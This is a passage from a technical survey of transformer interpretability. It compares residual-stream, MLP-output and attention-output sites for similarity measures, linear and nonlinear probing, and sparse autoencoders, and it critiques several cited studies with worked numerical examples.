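| Pythia-160M | 12 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
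| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The effective depth of the updates is between 1.3 and 2.1. It would be close to the number of layers if the updates were uncorrelated, so they closely resemble each other from layer to layer. Sampling error accounts for a little of this similarity. With 10,000 inputs, CKA between unrelated random vectors is 0.09 instead of 0 at width 1,024, and would be about 0.3 at width 4,096. The values in the table, 0.60 to 0.85, are well above both.

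The relative update sizes in the last column are smaller in deeper models, roughly as expected from addition alone. Uncorrelated updates of equal size would average 0.47 of the stream's length in a 12-layer model, 0.31 with 32 layers and 0.23 with 64. The decline therefore needs no special explanation. Real updates are correlated, though, so the close match isn't evidence that this ideal case describes them accurately.

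These updates are whole-block updates, a_l + m_l, so the table can't show how similar the MLP outputs are from layer to layer. The attention and MLP outputs could each vary more or less than their sum. Gahtan and colleagues also used `hidden_states`, whose last entry is already normalised in some models, such as Llama, so the last update in those models may be the difference between a normalised vector and a raw one. This probably changes little, because each model has 12 to 64 updates.

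To find out why effective depth falls below the ideal value, Gahtan and colleagues made the ideal case more realistic in steps. When they gave the updates their measured sizes, all sixteen models were still 17% to 77% below the new prediction. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the prediction dropped below the measured value in every model. Correlation between updates is therefore enough to explain the low values. The prediction may be too low because it uses only the average similarity at each distance between layers.

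They also tested whether carrying the stream forward makes the block outputs similar. They trained small 12-layer character-level models on Shakespeare, with each sublayer multiplying the stream by a factor γ before adding its output (γ = 1 in ordinary models). Effective depth was about 1.1 with γ at 1 or 0.75, and rose to 3.2 at 0.25. However, the models with γ at 0.5 or below learned no more than how common each character is. The difference in effective depth was already there at initialisation, so failed training can't have caused all of it. But this is weak evidence about working language models with less carry-over, because none of the models with a clearly higher effective depth worked.

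### How large the writes are and where they point

CKA ignores overall scale, so it misses one of the main differences between the sites. The stream gets longer as writes accumulate, and a write of a given length then changes its direction less. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this separately for attention and the MLP in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths word problems. For the MLP, they divided the length of m_l by the length of the mid-block stream h'_l. (In their notation, h_l is the stream entering a layer, so their layer numbers are off by one from the block outputs.)

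The stream grew rapidly with depth, while the writes grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the writes stayed fairly steady in size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and grew again in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In the Qwen 3 models, the later writes shrank less relative to the stream, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers mattered less than the late ones. So the drop in the middle is not a general property of transformers.

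Csordás and colleagues explain why a pre-normalisation model tends to behave this way. Each sublayer receives a normalised input, so at initialisation its output has the same expected length at every depth, while the stream keeps growing. A later layer could keep up by learning larger weights, but most training includes weight decay, which penalises them. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, add that even writes at right angles to the stream make it longer, and only writes that point consistently against it would stop the growth. Their architecture separates the stream's length from its direction, and they report that the streams of ordinary models in their experiments were up to 120 times longer than those in their architecture.

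They also point out that normalisation removes the stream's length from the sublayer's input, so two tokens whose streams point the same way but have different lengths get the same MLP output. Larger weights can't fix this. An MLP output of length 1 at right angles to both streams would turn a stream of length 2 by 27 degrees but a stream of length 20 by only 3 degrees. The two tokens are therefore identical at the MLP output, but at the block output the same write has changed the direction of the shorter stream much more.

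Csordás and colleagues then measured whether each write points with or against the stream by taking the cosine between the write and the stream it is added to. They interpreted a negative cosine as erasing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and zero as writing something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle, at about the same place where the writes became relatively smaller. The results were similar in the other Llama and Qwen models.

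Layer 5 of the six-layer example would count as erasing by this measure. But in a stream with many features, a write can change several of them in ways that a single cosine doesn't show. If the stream is (4, 3) and the write is (−2, 3), the write halves the first feature and doubles the second. Its cosine with the stream is 0.06, so it would count as adding something new. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such mixtures and that it fits poorly with features in superposition.

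A relatively small write may still matter a lot. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping one layer at a time and rerunning the model. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what later layers added to the stream, and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. But it changed the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction, in steps that depend little on one another. The small effects on later layers are more convincing because they are the largest recorded over all positions and prompts.

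Another argument by Csordás and colleagues also depends on the choice of site. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so they inferred that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. But they measured the error relative to the length of the whole stream. If a layer of the larger model added something entirely new that was a tenth as long as the stream, failing to predict it would add at most about 0.1 to the relative error. Predicting each layer's update instead of the stream would be a harder test of whether the larger model computes anything new.

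### Massive activations

In many models, the first token's residual stream vector becomes far longer than those of other tokens. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations, whether they occur in a few tokens or a few coordinates. Gahtan and colleagues report that the ratio of the first token's vector length to that of the others peaks at 310 in Llama 3.1 8B and 203 in Mistral 7B, both at layer 2, and at 11 in Gemma 3 12B. The peak is between 10 and 42 in the Pythia models, and the ratio never exceeds 3 in OLMo-2.

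These large values are prominent in the writes of the layer that produces them. The stream then carries them forward without further writes, so they appear in every block output until a later layer cancels them. A curve of average stream length can therefore jump at one early layer and stay high because of a single token. In a 100-token prompt, one token whose vector is 310 times as long as the others makes the average length about four times as large.

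Gahtan and colleagues checked whether these tokens had distorted their results. Dividing each token's vector by its length before averaging put all sixteen models below the ideal value, including Gemma 3 12B, which went from 17% above it to 34% below. Removing the main direction of variation at each layer also put all sixteen below. When they used only the second token of each passage, all but the six-layer Pythia-70M were below. Massive activations therefore did not cause the low effective depths.

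Gahtan and colleagues stress that the gap below the ideal value clusters by model family, at about 40% in OLMo-2 but only 21% to 24% in Llama and Mistral. With every token scaled to the same length, the gap is 41% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 40% to 41% in OLMo-2. Most of the apparent difference between these families seems to come from the first token.

In Llama, the distortion may come from the special token that the tokeniser puts at the start of every passage. That token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every passage. Its share of a passage's average depends only on how many tokens the passage has, so the unadjusted measurement probably picks up passage length in part.

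Extreme coordinates can similarly make a cosine misleading. For example, if the stream is (100, 1) and the write is (−1, 1), the write removes 1% of the large coordinate and doubles the small one, but its cosine with the stream is −0.7. Under the interpretation Csordás and colleagues use, this write mostly erases what is in the stream, even though the small coordinate may carry the information.

### Opposite effects of attention and the MLP

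In layer 2 of the three-layer toy model, the MLP cancelled what attention had just added. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a partial cancellation in real models while studying how they represent a multiple-choice prompt. For each layer, he calculated how the streams of the prompt's tokens vary together, and summarised the result as an effective rank. This is roughly the number of independent directions over which the tokens spread:

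```
C = H H^T / D          (H has one row per token, after subtracting the mean token)
p_i = eigenvalue i of C / sum of all eigenvalues
effective rank = exp( - sum of p_i log p_i )
```

Effective rank compares the tokens of one prompt at one layer, whereas Gahtan and colleagues' CKA compares layers over many passages. Across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the model and then rose again. Eliasof calls this minimum a bottleneck. In Qwen2.5-7B, it came about a tenth of the way through.

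He then recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks. At the bottleneck, attention raised effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Each change had the same sign in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Together, the two average changes lower effective rank by about 2%, and block outputs would show only this net change.

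The intervals are wide, and the result covers just two models. Pythia's parallel blocks have no true mid-block stream, so adding the MLP output first would be equally valid, and it could give different percentages because effective rank isn't additive. The result is easier to interpret in Qwen2.5-7B, where the MLP receives the stream after attention's output has been added.

Massive activations might explain part of the bottleneck. If we ignore the subtraction of the mean, ten token vectors of equal length at right angles to each other have an effective rank of 10. Making one 30 times longer lowers the effective rank to 1.1, although the other nine haven't changed. Gahtan and colleagues cite work by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues that traces massive first-token activations and this kind of compression within a layer to the same mechanism. If that applies here, the MLP may lower effective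 rank by enlarging one token's vector rather than by combining the content of the prompt.

Eliasof repeated the analysis with every token scaled to the same length, and a minimum inside the model still appeared for 91% of prompts. But he scaled the tokens after subtracting the mean. If one token is large enough to dominate the mean, subtracting it leaves all the other tokens pointing in nearly the same direction, and scaling them afterwards doesn't undo that. Leaving out the first token before calculating the mean would be a better test.

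## Probing for a property at each site

Researchers fit a probe to activations from inputs with known labels and test it on inputs left out of the fitting. For a yes-or-no property, the probe is usually logistic regression:

```
P(property | x) = σ(w · x + b)
```

Here x is the activation, w and b are the learned weights and offset, and σ turns the result into a probability. Probes for a numerical property, such as distance, usually use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

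If the probe does well on the block output, the property is available by that layer, whichever component supplied it. If it does well on the MLP output, the property is present in what that one MLP adds. In both cases the property is decodable, meaning that this kind of probe can recover it, but the model may not use it.

### What an MLP output can hold

The MLP output at a token depends only on that token's mid-block stream, since the MLP's weights are fixed and it takes no input from other tokens. It therefore can't contain any information about a property y that the mid-block stream lacks. In information theory, this is a case of the data-processing inequality:

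```
I(y; m_l) ≤ I(y; h'_l)
```

I(y; x) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. The MLP output may well hold less information than the residual stream. For instance, it lacks any property that shows up only in the length of the stream vector, because the normalisation before the MLP removes that length.

The inequality concerns the best possible classifier, which could compute any function of the activation. A linear probe is much more limited, and the MLP can do some of the nonlinear work in advance. Suppose that the stream holds two features, x_1 and x_2, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that the property is whether they have the same sign. A linear classifier on (x_1, x_2) can get at most three of the four combinations right. Now give the MLP two neurons, and ignore normalisation:

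```
ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(-x_1 - x_2) = 2 if the signs match, 0 if they differ
```

If the MLP writes this sum to the stream, a linear probe on the MLP output is always right. How well a probe does on the block output depends on where the MLP writes it:

| Where the MLP writes | Best linear accuracy, mid-block stream | MLP output | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused third coordinate | 75% | 100% | 100% |
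| The first coordinate, on top of x_1 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

In the second case, (−1, −1) becomes (1, −1), while (1, −1) stays the same. The two inputs have the same block output, so no probe, even a nonlinear one, could tell them apart. The MLP output can therefore hold information that the block output lacks, and the inequality applies only to the mid-block stream.

A property can also be easier to decode from an MLP's output than from the residual stream when the MLP passes on that property and little else, even if it computes nothing new about it. The stream contains everything written so far, so a probe trained on limited data has to find the relevant directions among many irrelevant ones.

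The inequality doesn't apply to accumulated MLP writes, the sum of all MLP outputs up to a layer. If an early MLP writes a vector and a later attention sublayer writes its negative, the vector stays in the accumulated writes but disappears from the stream. A higher probe score on the accumulated writes than on the stream could therefore reflect information that the stream lacks.

### Splitting one probe's score among the writes

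Researchers usually train a new probe for each site and layer. Another option is to train one linear probe on the block output of layer l and apply its direction w to every write. Since the block output is the embedding plus all the writes, the probe's score (before σ) splits exactly:

```
w · h_l + b = b + w · h_0 + (w · a_1 + w · m_1) + ... + (w · a_l + w · m_l)
```

In the three-layer toy model, the final stream was (2, 4). A probe with w = (−1, 1) and b = 0 gives it a score of 2, made up as follows:

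| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | | | −1 |
| Attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MLP | −2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The MLP writes contribute nothing in total, but only because layer 3's contribution offsets the other two.

A large contribution doesn't help distinguish two classes if it is the same for every input. The difference between a write's average contribution in one class and in the other is more useful. These differences add up to the difference for the whole stream, but accuracies don't add up this way, so it makes no sense to say that an MLP contributed 12 points of a probe's accuracy.

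In the six-layer example, a new probe trained on layer 5's write was right 73% of the time, even though that layer removed part of the class signal. A fixed probe trained on the final residual stream would give layer 2 a contribution of +1 and layer 5 a contribution of −0.6. So a new probe measures how well one can recover the property from a write, while a fixed probe measures how the write changed that probe's score.

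How the probe's score splits across layers depends on the chosen direction. If an early layer writes the property in one direction and a later layer moves it to another, the later layer will account for the score of a probe trained on the final stream. A probe may also give weight to a direction that contains nothing about the property, because this subtracts noise shared with a more useful direction. The split counts only direct contributions, so when an MLP adds a lot to the score because an earlier write gave it the right input, the earlier write's role is not counted.

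The method requires a linear probe and an architecture in which the block output is a plain sum. If the probe was trained on standardised activations, one can fold the fixed scale of each coordinate into the probe's weights w. If it was trained on the output of a normalisation, one has to hold each token's scaling factor at its recorded value.

### Depth perception before and after robot training

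Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, compared the residual stream with accumulated MLP writes in two models. Molmo2-ER is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. MolmoAct2-LIBERO is a version of it trained further to control a robot, with an added component that produces actions. The two architectures are otherwise the same, and both models have 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35 here.

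The robot model's extra training had three stages. The model first learned to predict actions as tokens, on a mixture of robot and general data. Its developers then trained the action component with the rest of the model frozen. Finally, they trained the whole model on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks.

Hackett and colleagues probed for depth, the distance from the camera to each point in an image. They took the reference depths from Depth-Anything-3, a model that estimates depth from images. They trained a new nonlinear probe with 41.8 million parameters on the image-token activations at each layer of each model. The score is the fraction of pixels where the predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the reference, after adjusting scale and offset for each image. They held out a quarter of the robot recordings for validation, so near-identical frames from one recording could not appear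 in both sets.

In the original model, the stream scored 0.71 at layer 0, dipped to 0.66 at layer 8 and finished at 0.75. The accumulated MLP writes scored 0.80 to 0.84, and the two curves converged only in the last few layers. In the robot model, the stream scored lower at every layer. The gap was 0.04 at layer 20, but from layer 28 to layer 35 the robot model's score fell by 0.123 to 0.506, while the original model's rose by 0.040. The robot model's accumulated MLP writes had a similar curve to the original's for the first two thirds of the layers, then fell sharply from about 0.68 to 0.38, below the stream's score.

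Linear ridge probes gave the same ordering of the two sites within each model. By the final layer of the robot model, they explained only about 3% of the variation in depth from the accumulated writes.

Hackett and colleagues treat the higher scores for accumulated writes as an open question, but suggest that the large image and text embeddings mask the depth signal in the stream. For most of the model, the stream is 100 to 1,000 times as long as a single MLP write. Their first-layer result supports this kind of explanation. The accumulated sum there is just one MLP output, so the mid-block stream must contain at least as much information about depth, and the higher score presumably means that depth is easier to learn from the write. Probing the stream minus its embedding would test their suggestion directly. Sample size may also matter, because the settings list only 400 samples for a probe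 with tens of millions of parameters.

They then looked for the cause of the late drop by zeroing some writes and training a new probe on the final block output. They did this for attention and the MLP separately, in both models, over twelve windows of three layers. Removing the robot model's last three MLP writes raised the score from 0.506 to 0.584, the largest gain of any window. Removing the previous three raised it by 0.050, and no earlier MLP window changed it by more than 0.036.

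Part of this gain comes simply from going back to an earlier state of the stream. If all six writes of the last three layers are removed, what remains is the block output of layer 32, whose score is known from the main experiment. Adding it to the results gives a fuller comparison:

| Writes kept in layers 33–35 | Robot model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 0.506 | 0.752 |
| Attention only | 0.584 | 0.767 |
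| MLP only | 0.537 | 0.749 |
| Neither | 0.576 | 0.754 |

In the robot model, the last three layers lower the depth probe's score from 0.576 at layer 32 to 0.506. With only those layers' attention writes, the score is 0.584, and with only their MLP writes, it is 0.537. This supports the conclusion that the late MLPs are mainly responsible for the drop. But 0.584 is only slightly above layer 32's score, so it does not show that removing the late MLPs makes much more depth information available, and it is still far below the original model's 0.752.

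Each ablation score comes from a single training run of the probe. The residual stream usually changes slowly from layer to layer, but the robot model's scores differ by as much as 0.063 between neighbouring layers (5 and 6), so single runs may well be off by a few hundredths. The gain of 0.078 is larger than that, but the gains of 0.03 from removing attention writes are not. Hackett and colleagues therefore base their argument on the pattern across all the windows.

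The study covers one pair of models and one set of images, and it measures agreement with another model's depth estimates. Hackett and colleagues use a new probe for each ablation, so a higher score doesn't show that the original representation of depth has returned. They don't claim that removing the writes would improve the robot's behaviour.

The main limitation for someone choosing a site is that the probes used summed writes instead of single MLP outputs. Like the residual stream, the sum is a running total, so a high score at layer 20 may come entirely from earlier MLPs. These curves therefore don't show which individual MLP outputs encode depth.

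### Small models in which the sites agree

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, found almost no difference between probing the residual stream and probing the individual outputs added to it. They trained small transformers on arithmetic and probed for intermediate results. In one experiment, a one-layer model had to compute a² − b² modulo 113. It could work out a² and b² separately, or multiply a + b by a − b. Linear and nonlinear probes on the stream after attention recovered a² and −b² almost perfectly and failed on a + b and a − b. Probes on the attention and MLP outputs gave extremely similar results.

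In this experiment, probes on the attention output and the mid-block stream had to agree. The probes used activations at the last token, which is the same in every input and so always has the same embedding. With only one layer, the mid-block stream is the attention output plus a constant, which a linear probe can absorb into its offset. The depth study had 36 layers and a different embedding for every image patch, so the two results don't conflict.

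An arithmetic experiment shows why the type of probe matters. The model had two tasks, each of which needed two of three intermediate values. Linear probes recovered only the two values needed for the current task, whereas nonlinear probes also recovered the third. A more powerful probe may compute a value itself, making it seem as if the value was already in the model.

Lepori and colleagues' method, circuit probing, examines what a sublayer adds to the residual stream. It searches for a subset of the sublayer's neurons whose combined output points in a distinct direction for each value of the hypothesised variable. To test the subset, they compare its output on new inputs with one reference output for each value, and classify each input by the nearest match. They then remove the subset and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

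They applied this to GPT-2 Small to test where it represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Accuracy rose for every MLP after layer 6, and removing the subset found in layer 6's attention hurt the model's verb agreement most. Since an MLP uses only its own token's stream, they inferred that the information is in the stream after layer 6 but not before.

If an MLP's output contains information about a property, its input must contain that information too, by the data-processing inequality. The converse doesn't hold, because an MLP's output can omit information that was available in its input. The paper's linear probes recovered the subject's number from early layers onward and stayed near-perfect throughout the network. A low probe score at an MLP output is therefore poor evidence that the residual stream lacks a property.

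### A signal that the stream keeps and later writes lack

A property can also stay decodable from the residual stream after later writes to the stream stop contributing to it. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama 3 8B questions along with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer it would give from memory. They trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer to detect whether the passage contradicted the remembered answer.

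Probe scores for the block output, MLP output and attention output rose together and peaked at layer 14. After that, the block output's score declined only slightly, while both sublayer outputs scored well below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later sublayers add no information about the conflict. This would fit the pattern, because the block output is a running total and can retain what earlier layers added, but the lower scores could also mean that the later sublayers add less information rather than none.

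Each probe was trained 20 times with different random seeds, and the training and test sets had no questions in common. The results in Llama 2 7B were similar on three datasets. These controls rule out memorised questions and lucky runs, but the two classes differ in their passages, so a probe could partly be detecting how the conflicting passages are written.

The paper's other analysis measured how strongly each activation is concentrated in a few coordinates. From the middle layers on, the block output was more concentrated when the model followed the passage than when it answered from memory, but the MLP and attention outputs showed no clear pattern. Because these measures depend on individual coordinates, a few extreme values in the residual stream could be causing the difference.

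### Higher scores from writes, with weak controls

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, report better results from sublayer outputs than from the stream. They gave Gemma 2 9B a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 to earn points. The prompt attached pain to choosing 3 or pleasure to choosing 2, with an intensity from 1 to 10. They then used ridge regression to predict the intensity from activations in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) at the best layer:

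| Intensity and token position | Block output | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, last token | 0.652 | 0.696 | 0.800 |
| Pleasure, last token | 0.641 | 0.808 | 0.825 |
| Pain, best of last five tokens | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Pleasure, best of last five tokens | 0.813 | 0.847 | 0.870 |

Bianco and Shiller think the results at the last token are consistent with sublayers representing intensity more explicitly than the residual stream does. But much of the sublayers' advantage disappears when the probe can use any of the last five tokens. For pleasure, the MLP output's lead over the block output shrinks from 0.167 to 0.034.

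They also scored the probes on the same prompts used to fit them, as they acknowledge. There are only ten numerical intensities each for pain and pleasure, while the activations have thousands of coordinates. A linear model with so many weights could fit almost any labels, so the scores depend heavily on how the ridge penalty interacts with the shape of the activations at each site. The scores are therefore not good evidence that one site holds more information about intensity than another.

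A separate probe distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly at every site, starting from the first two layers. As a baseline, Bianco and Shiller fitted a classifier to word counts alone, which reached an AUC of 0.741 after they reversed its direction (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That is surprisingly low, because every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure", so word counts should separate them perfectly. The baseline was probably fitted or scored incorrectly, and the probe's success may reflect only which word the prompt contains.

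### Abstract rules in whole-layer updates

A stricter control is to test a probe on words that were not in its training data. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* with patterns such as ABBA, which could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". Each input had two complete examples of a pattern, followed by the first three words of a third. The researchers trained a linear probe on inputs from one vocabulary to identify the pattern, then tested it on inputs from another vocabulary with no words in common.

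Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. A probe for the last visible word did worse at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into more general rules.

The paper's probes read each layer's whole update, a_l + m_l, to remove much of what was already in the stream. This is a sensible way to study what a layer contributes, but it doesn't show whether attention or the MLP supplies the rule. Another analysis in the paper suggests that the distinction matters. It uses the lengths of layers' writes to measure how their activity is related over time. This measure changed gradually with depth for MLP outputs alone, but had a pronounced peak in the middle layers when attention was included.

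The choice of site also limits what the word probe can show. If a middle layer's update contains little information about the last word, the layer adds little about that word to the residual stream, but the word may still be fully available there from earlier writes. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has replaced words with rules.

The vocabulary control rules out shared words as an explanation, but a probe could still score 50% without identifying the full rule. The six patterns have only three possible beginnings (AAB, ABA and ABB), so a probe could recognise the beginning of the last, incomplete example and guess between the two possible endings. Guessing among all six patterns would score 17%. Only accuracy well above 50% would show that the update also contains information from the two complete examples.

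### Predicting brain activity from attention outputs

Neuroscientists compare the same kinds of sites when they use language models to predict brain activity. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) analysed fMRI brain scans of 63 people listening to stories. They fitted ridge regressions to predict the scans from BERT's activations, and tested the regressions on held-out parts of each story. They also accounted for basic features of speech, such as the rate of words and silences.

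They compared BERT's "embeddings" (the residual stream at each layer) with its "transformations" (the outputs of individual attention heads). With activations from all layers combined, the attention outputs predicted brain activity about as well as the residual stream did, and both did better than grammatical labels in most language areas. GPT-2 showed the same overall pattern. At earlier layers, the attention outputs explained more variation that the residual stream could not account for.

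Kumar and colleagues had expected attention outputs to match brain areas in a more layer-specific way than the residual stream, because the stream accumulates information from all earlier layers. The same reasoning applies to MLP outputs, but these results are not evidence of how well MLP outputs predict brain activity.

### A property can be decodable without the MLP computing it

Even a well-controlled probe on an MLP can find a property that was already in its input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this should happen routinely with neuron activations. Suppose that two neurons have opposite input weights, so that one receives a number z and the other receives −z. Then

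```
ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) = z
```

A linear probe can subtract one activation from the other and recover z exactly. The same identity holds for GELU, the smoother nonlinearity used in GPT-2. Real neurons don't come in such exact pairs, but there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Makelov and colleagues argue that two classes that are linearly separable in the stream remain approximately separable in the neuron activations.

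This argument should hold even for a random direction in the stream, so the property doesn't have to matter to the MLP or mean anything. The weights that map the neuron activations back to the stream may also discard whatever the probe uses. In GPT-2 Small, they map 3,072 neuron activations to 768 stream coordinates, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the classes stay approximately separable within these discarded dimensions, and use this to help explain a misleading result in activation patching.

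Probing the MLP output avoids the discarded dimensions, because everything in it reaches the stream. But the MLP output may contain a property because the MLP copied it, erased part of it, or wrote something correlated with it. Training the same kind of probe on the mid-block stream provides a baseline. If that probe does equally well, the comparison gives no evidence that the MLP computed the property. If the probe on the MLP output does clearly better, the MLP has at least made the property easier to decode, as in the example with matching signs.

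Lepori and colleagues found neurons in the layer 0 MLP of GPT-2 Small whose output distinguishes singular from plural nouns. They selected these neurons using nouns that were not the subject of the sentence. When they removed the neurons, the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects fell nearly to chance, whereas removing random sets of the same size had little effect. This is much better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the MLP helps to work out whether a noun is singular or plural.

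## Finding sparse features at each site

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels, unlike a probe, which tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Researchers can train an SAE the same way on the block output h_l or the MLP output m_l, but the features from the two sites help them answer different questions.

### The training objective

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually many times wider than its input. For an activation x:

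```
c    = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec c + b_dec
loss = ||x - x̂||² + α (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_D)
```

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the D directions form the dictionary. The activation c_i is how strongly feature i is active on this input. Many papers call the features "latents" because nothing guarantees that the model uses them. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each column, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations smaller and the columns longer. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

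In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained some of the first SAEs on language models, mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 described each feature from passages where it was active, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. Judged by the accuracy of these predictions, the features were much more interpretable than single coordinates, random directions or principal components, though the advantage nearly disappeared by the last layer.

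### What each dictionary has to cover

A dictionary for the MLP output only has to represent what one MLP adds to the residual stream, while a dictionary for the block output has to represent everything the stream still carries, including the token's embedding and what remains of the outputs of all earlier layers. Neither dictionary describes what caused the MLP to produce its output.

A transcoder is a sparse network that covers this missing step. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

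```
loss = ||MLP(x) - transcoder(x)||² + α (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_D)
```

| Tool | Input | Target | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the block output | h_l | h_l | What does the stream contain after layer l? |
| SAE on the MLP output | m_l | m_l | What does this MLP add? |
| Transcoder | normalised h'_l | m_l | What in the input makes this MLP add it? |

Suppose one neuron responds to "Paris" and another to "Berlin", and both write the same "capital city" direction. An SAE on the MLP output receives the same vector in both cases, so its features can't distinguish the two cities. A transcoder can have a separate feature for each city, both with the same output direction.

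A transcoder only approximates the MLP. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it may predict the right outputs without using the same internal mechanism. One proposed remedy is to also penalise differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the original model.

### Why stream dictionaries repeat features

If the MLP in layer 3 writes a direction that marks French text, and no later layer cancels it, the direction remains in every block output from layer 3 onwards. In a 32-layer model, 30 residual stream dictionaries would each need a feature for French, but only one MLP dictionary would, provided no other MLP writes the same direction.

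If each layer writes 1,000 new features and the residual stream keeps them all, the stream dictionary for layer l needs 1,000 × l entries. The dictionaries for 32 layers would then need 528,000 entries in total to cover 32,000 distinct features, because each feature is repeated in the dictionary of every later layer.

Cunningham and colleagues noticed this repetition when they traced a feature that predicts closing parentheses back through Pythia-70M. Many of the features they found at different layers had similar meanings and pointed in similar directions. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) cite Balagansky and colleagues' finding that SAEs on nearby stream layers learn very similar features, while SAEs on nearby MLPs learn disjoint sets, and conclude that training an SAE at every stream layer wastes computing power. This is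 fair if the aim is to list what each layer adds, but checking whether a feature is still available at layer 20 requires a dictionary for the stream at that layer.

One can find out where a stream feature came from by comparing its direction with those in other dictionaries. The block, MLP and attention outputs all share the stream's coordinates, so cosine similarities between their features are meaningful. If a stream feature at layer 12 closely matches one in layer 12's MLP dictionary and nothing in layer 11's stream dictionary, layer 12's MLP probably wrote it. The matching features should also be active on the same tokens.

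This comparison can mislead because the layer 11 dictionary may have missed a feature that was already in the stream, or attention may have copied the feature from another token, where an earlier MLP wrote it.

### How long a feature stays active

If the residual stream carries features forward, a dictionary shared by all layers should have features that switch on at one layer and stay on in later ones. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training one SAE on the block outputs of every layer, with each layer's vector as a separate training example. Their main SAEs had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions and kept 32 features active per vector.

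Most features were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but on a single prompt most were active at only one layer, which could differ between prompts.

Lawson and colleagues measured how a feature's activity is spread across layers by taking the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by how active the feature is there. If a feature is active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 10 on another, the variance is 9 across the two tokens but 0 on each token separately. If it stays equally active from layer 4 to layer 10 on both tokens, the variance is the same for one token as for both. In the models they studied, a feature's variance on a single token was about 1% to 10% of its variance across tokens.

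Those percentages are less extreme than they seem. In a 24-layer model, they would roughly fit features that stay active for two to six adjacent layers, if features are active about equally often at every depth. The plots for single prompts mostly show features active at isolated layers, so the average probably also includes some longer runs.

Lawson and colleagues had expected features to stay active across more layers, and they suggest that the way the stream represents information drifts between layers. To allow for this drift, they repeated the experiment after applying a learned transformation to each layer's activations to bring them closer to the final layer's coordinates. The features stayed active across only slightly more layers. They also found few pairs of features with nearly the same direction, so the SAE had probably not learned a separate copy of each feature for every layer.

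The limit of 32 active features may be part of the reason. The stream grows with depth, and Lawson and colleagues standardised each vector before encoding it, so a write of constant size makes up less and less of the SAE's input. Newer features can then push its feature out of the top 32. The SAE feature would switch off while its direction was still in the stream, and a probe might still recover the property. An inactive SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the stream has lost the information.

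### Direct comparisons between sites

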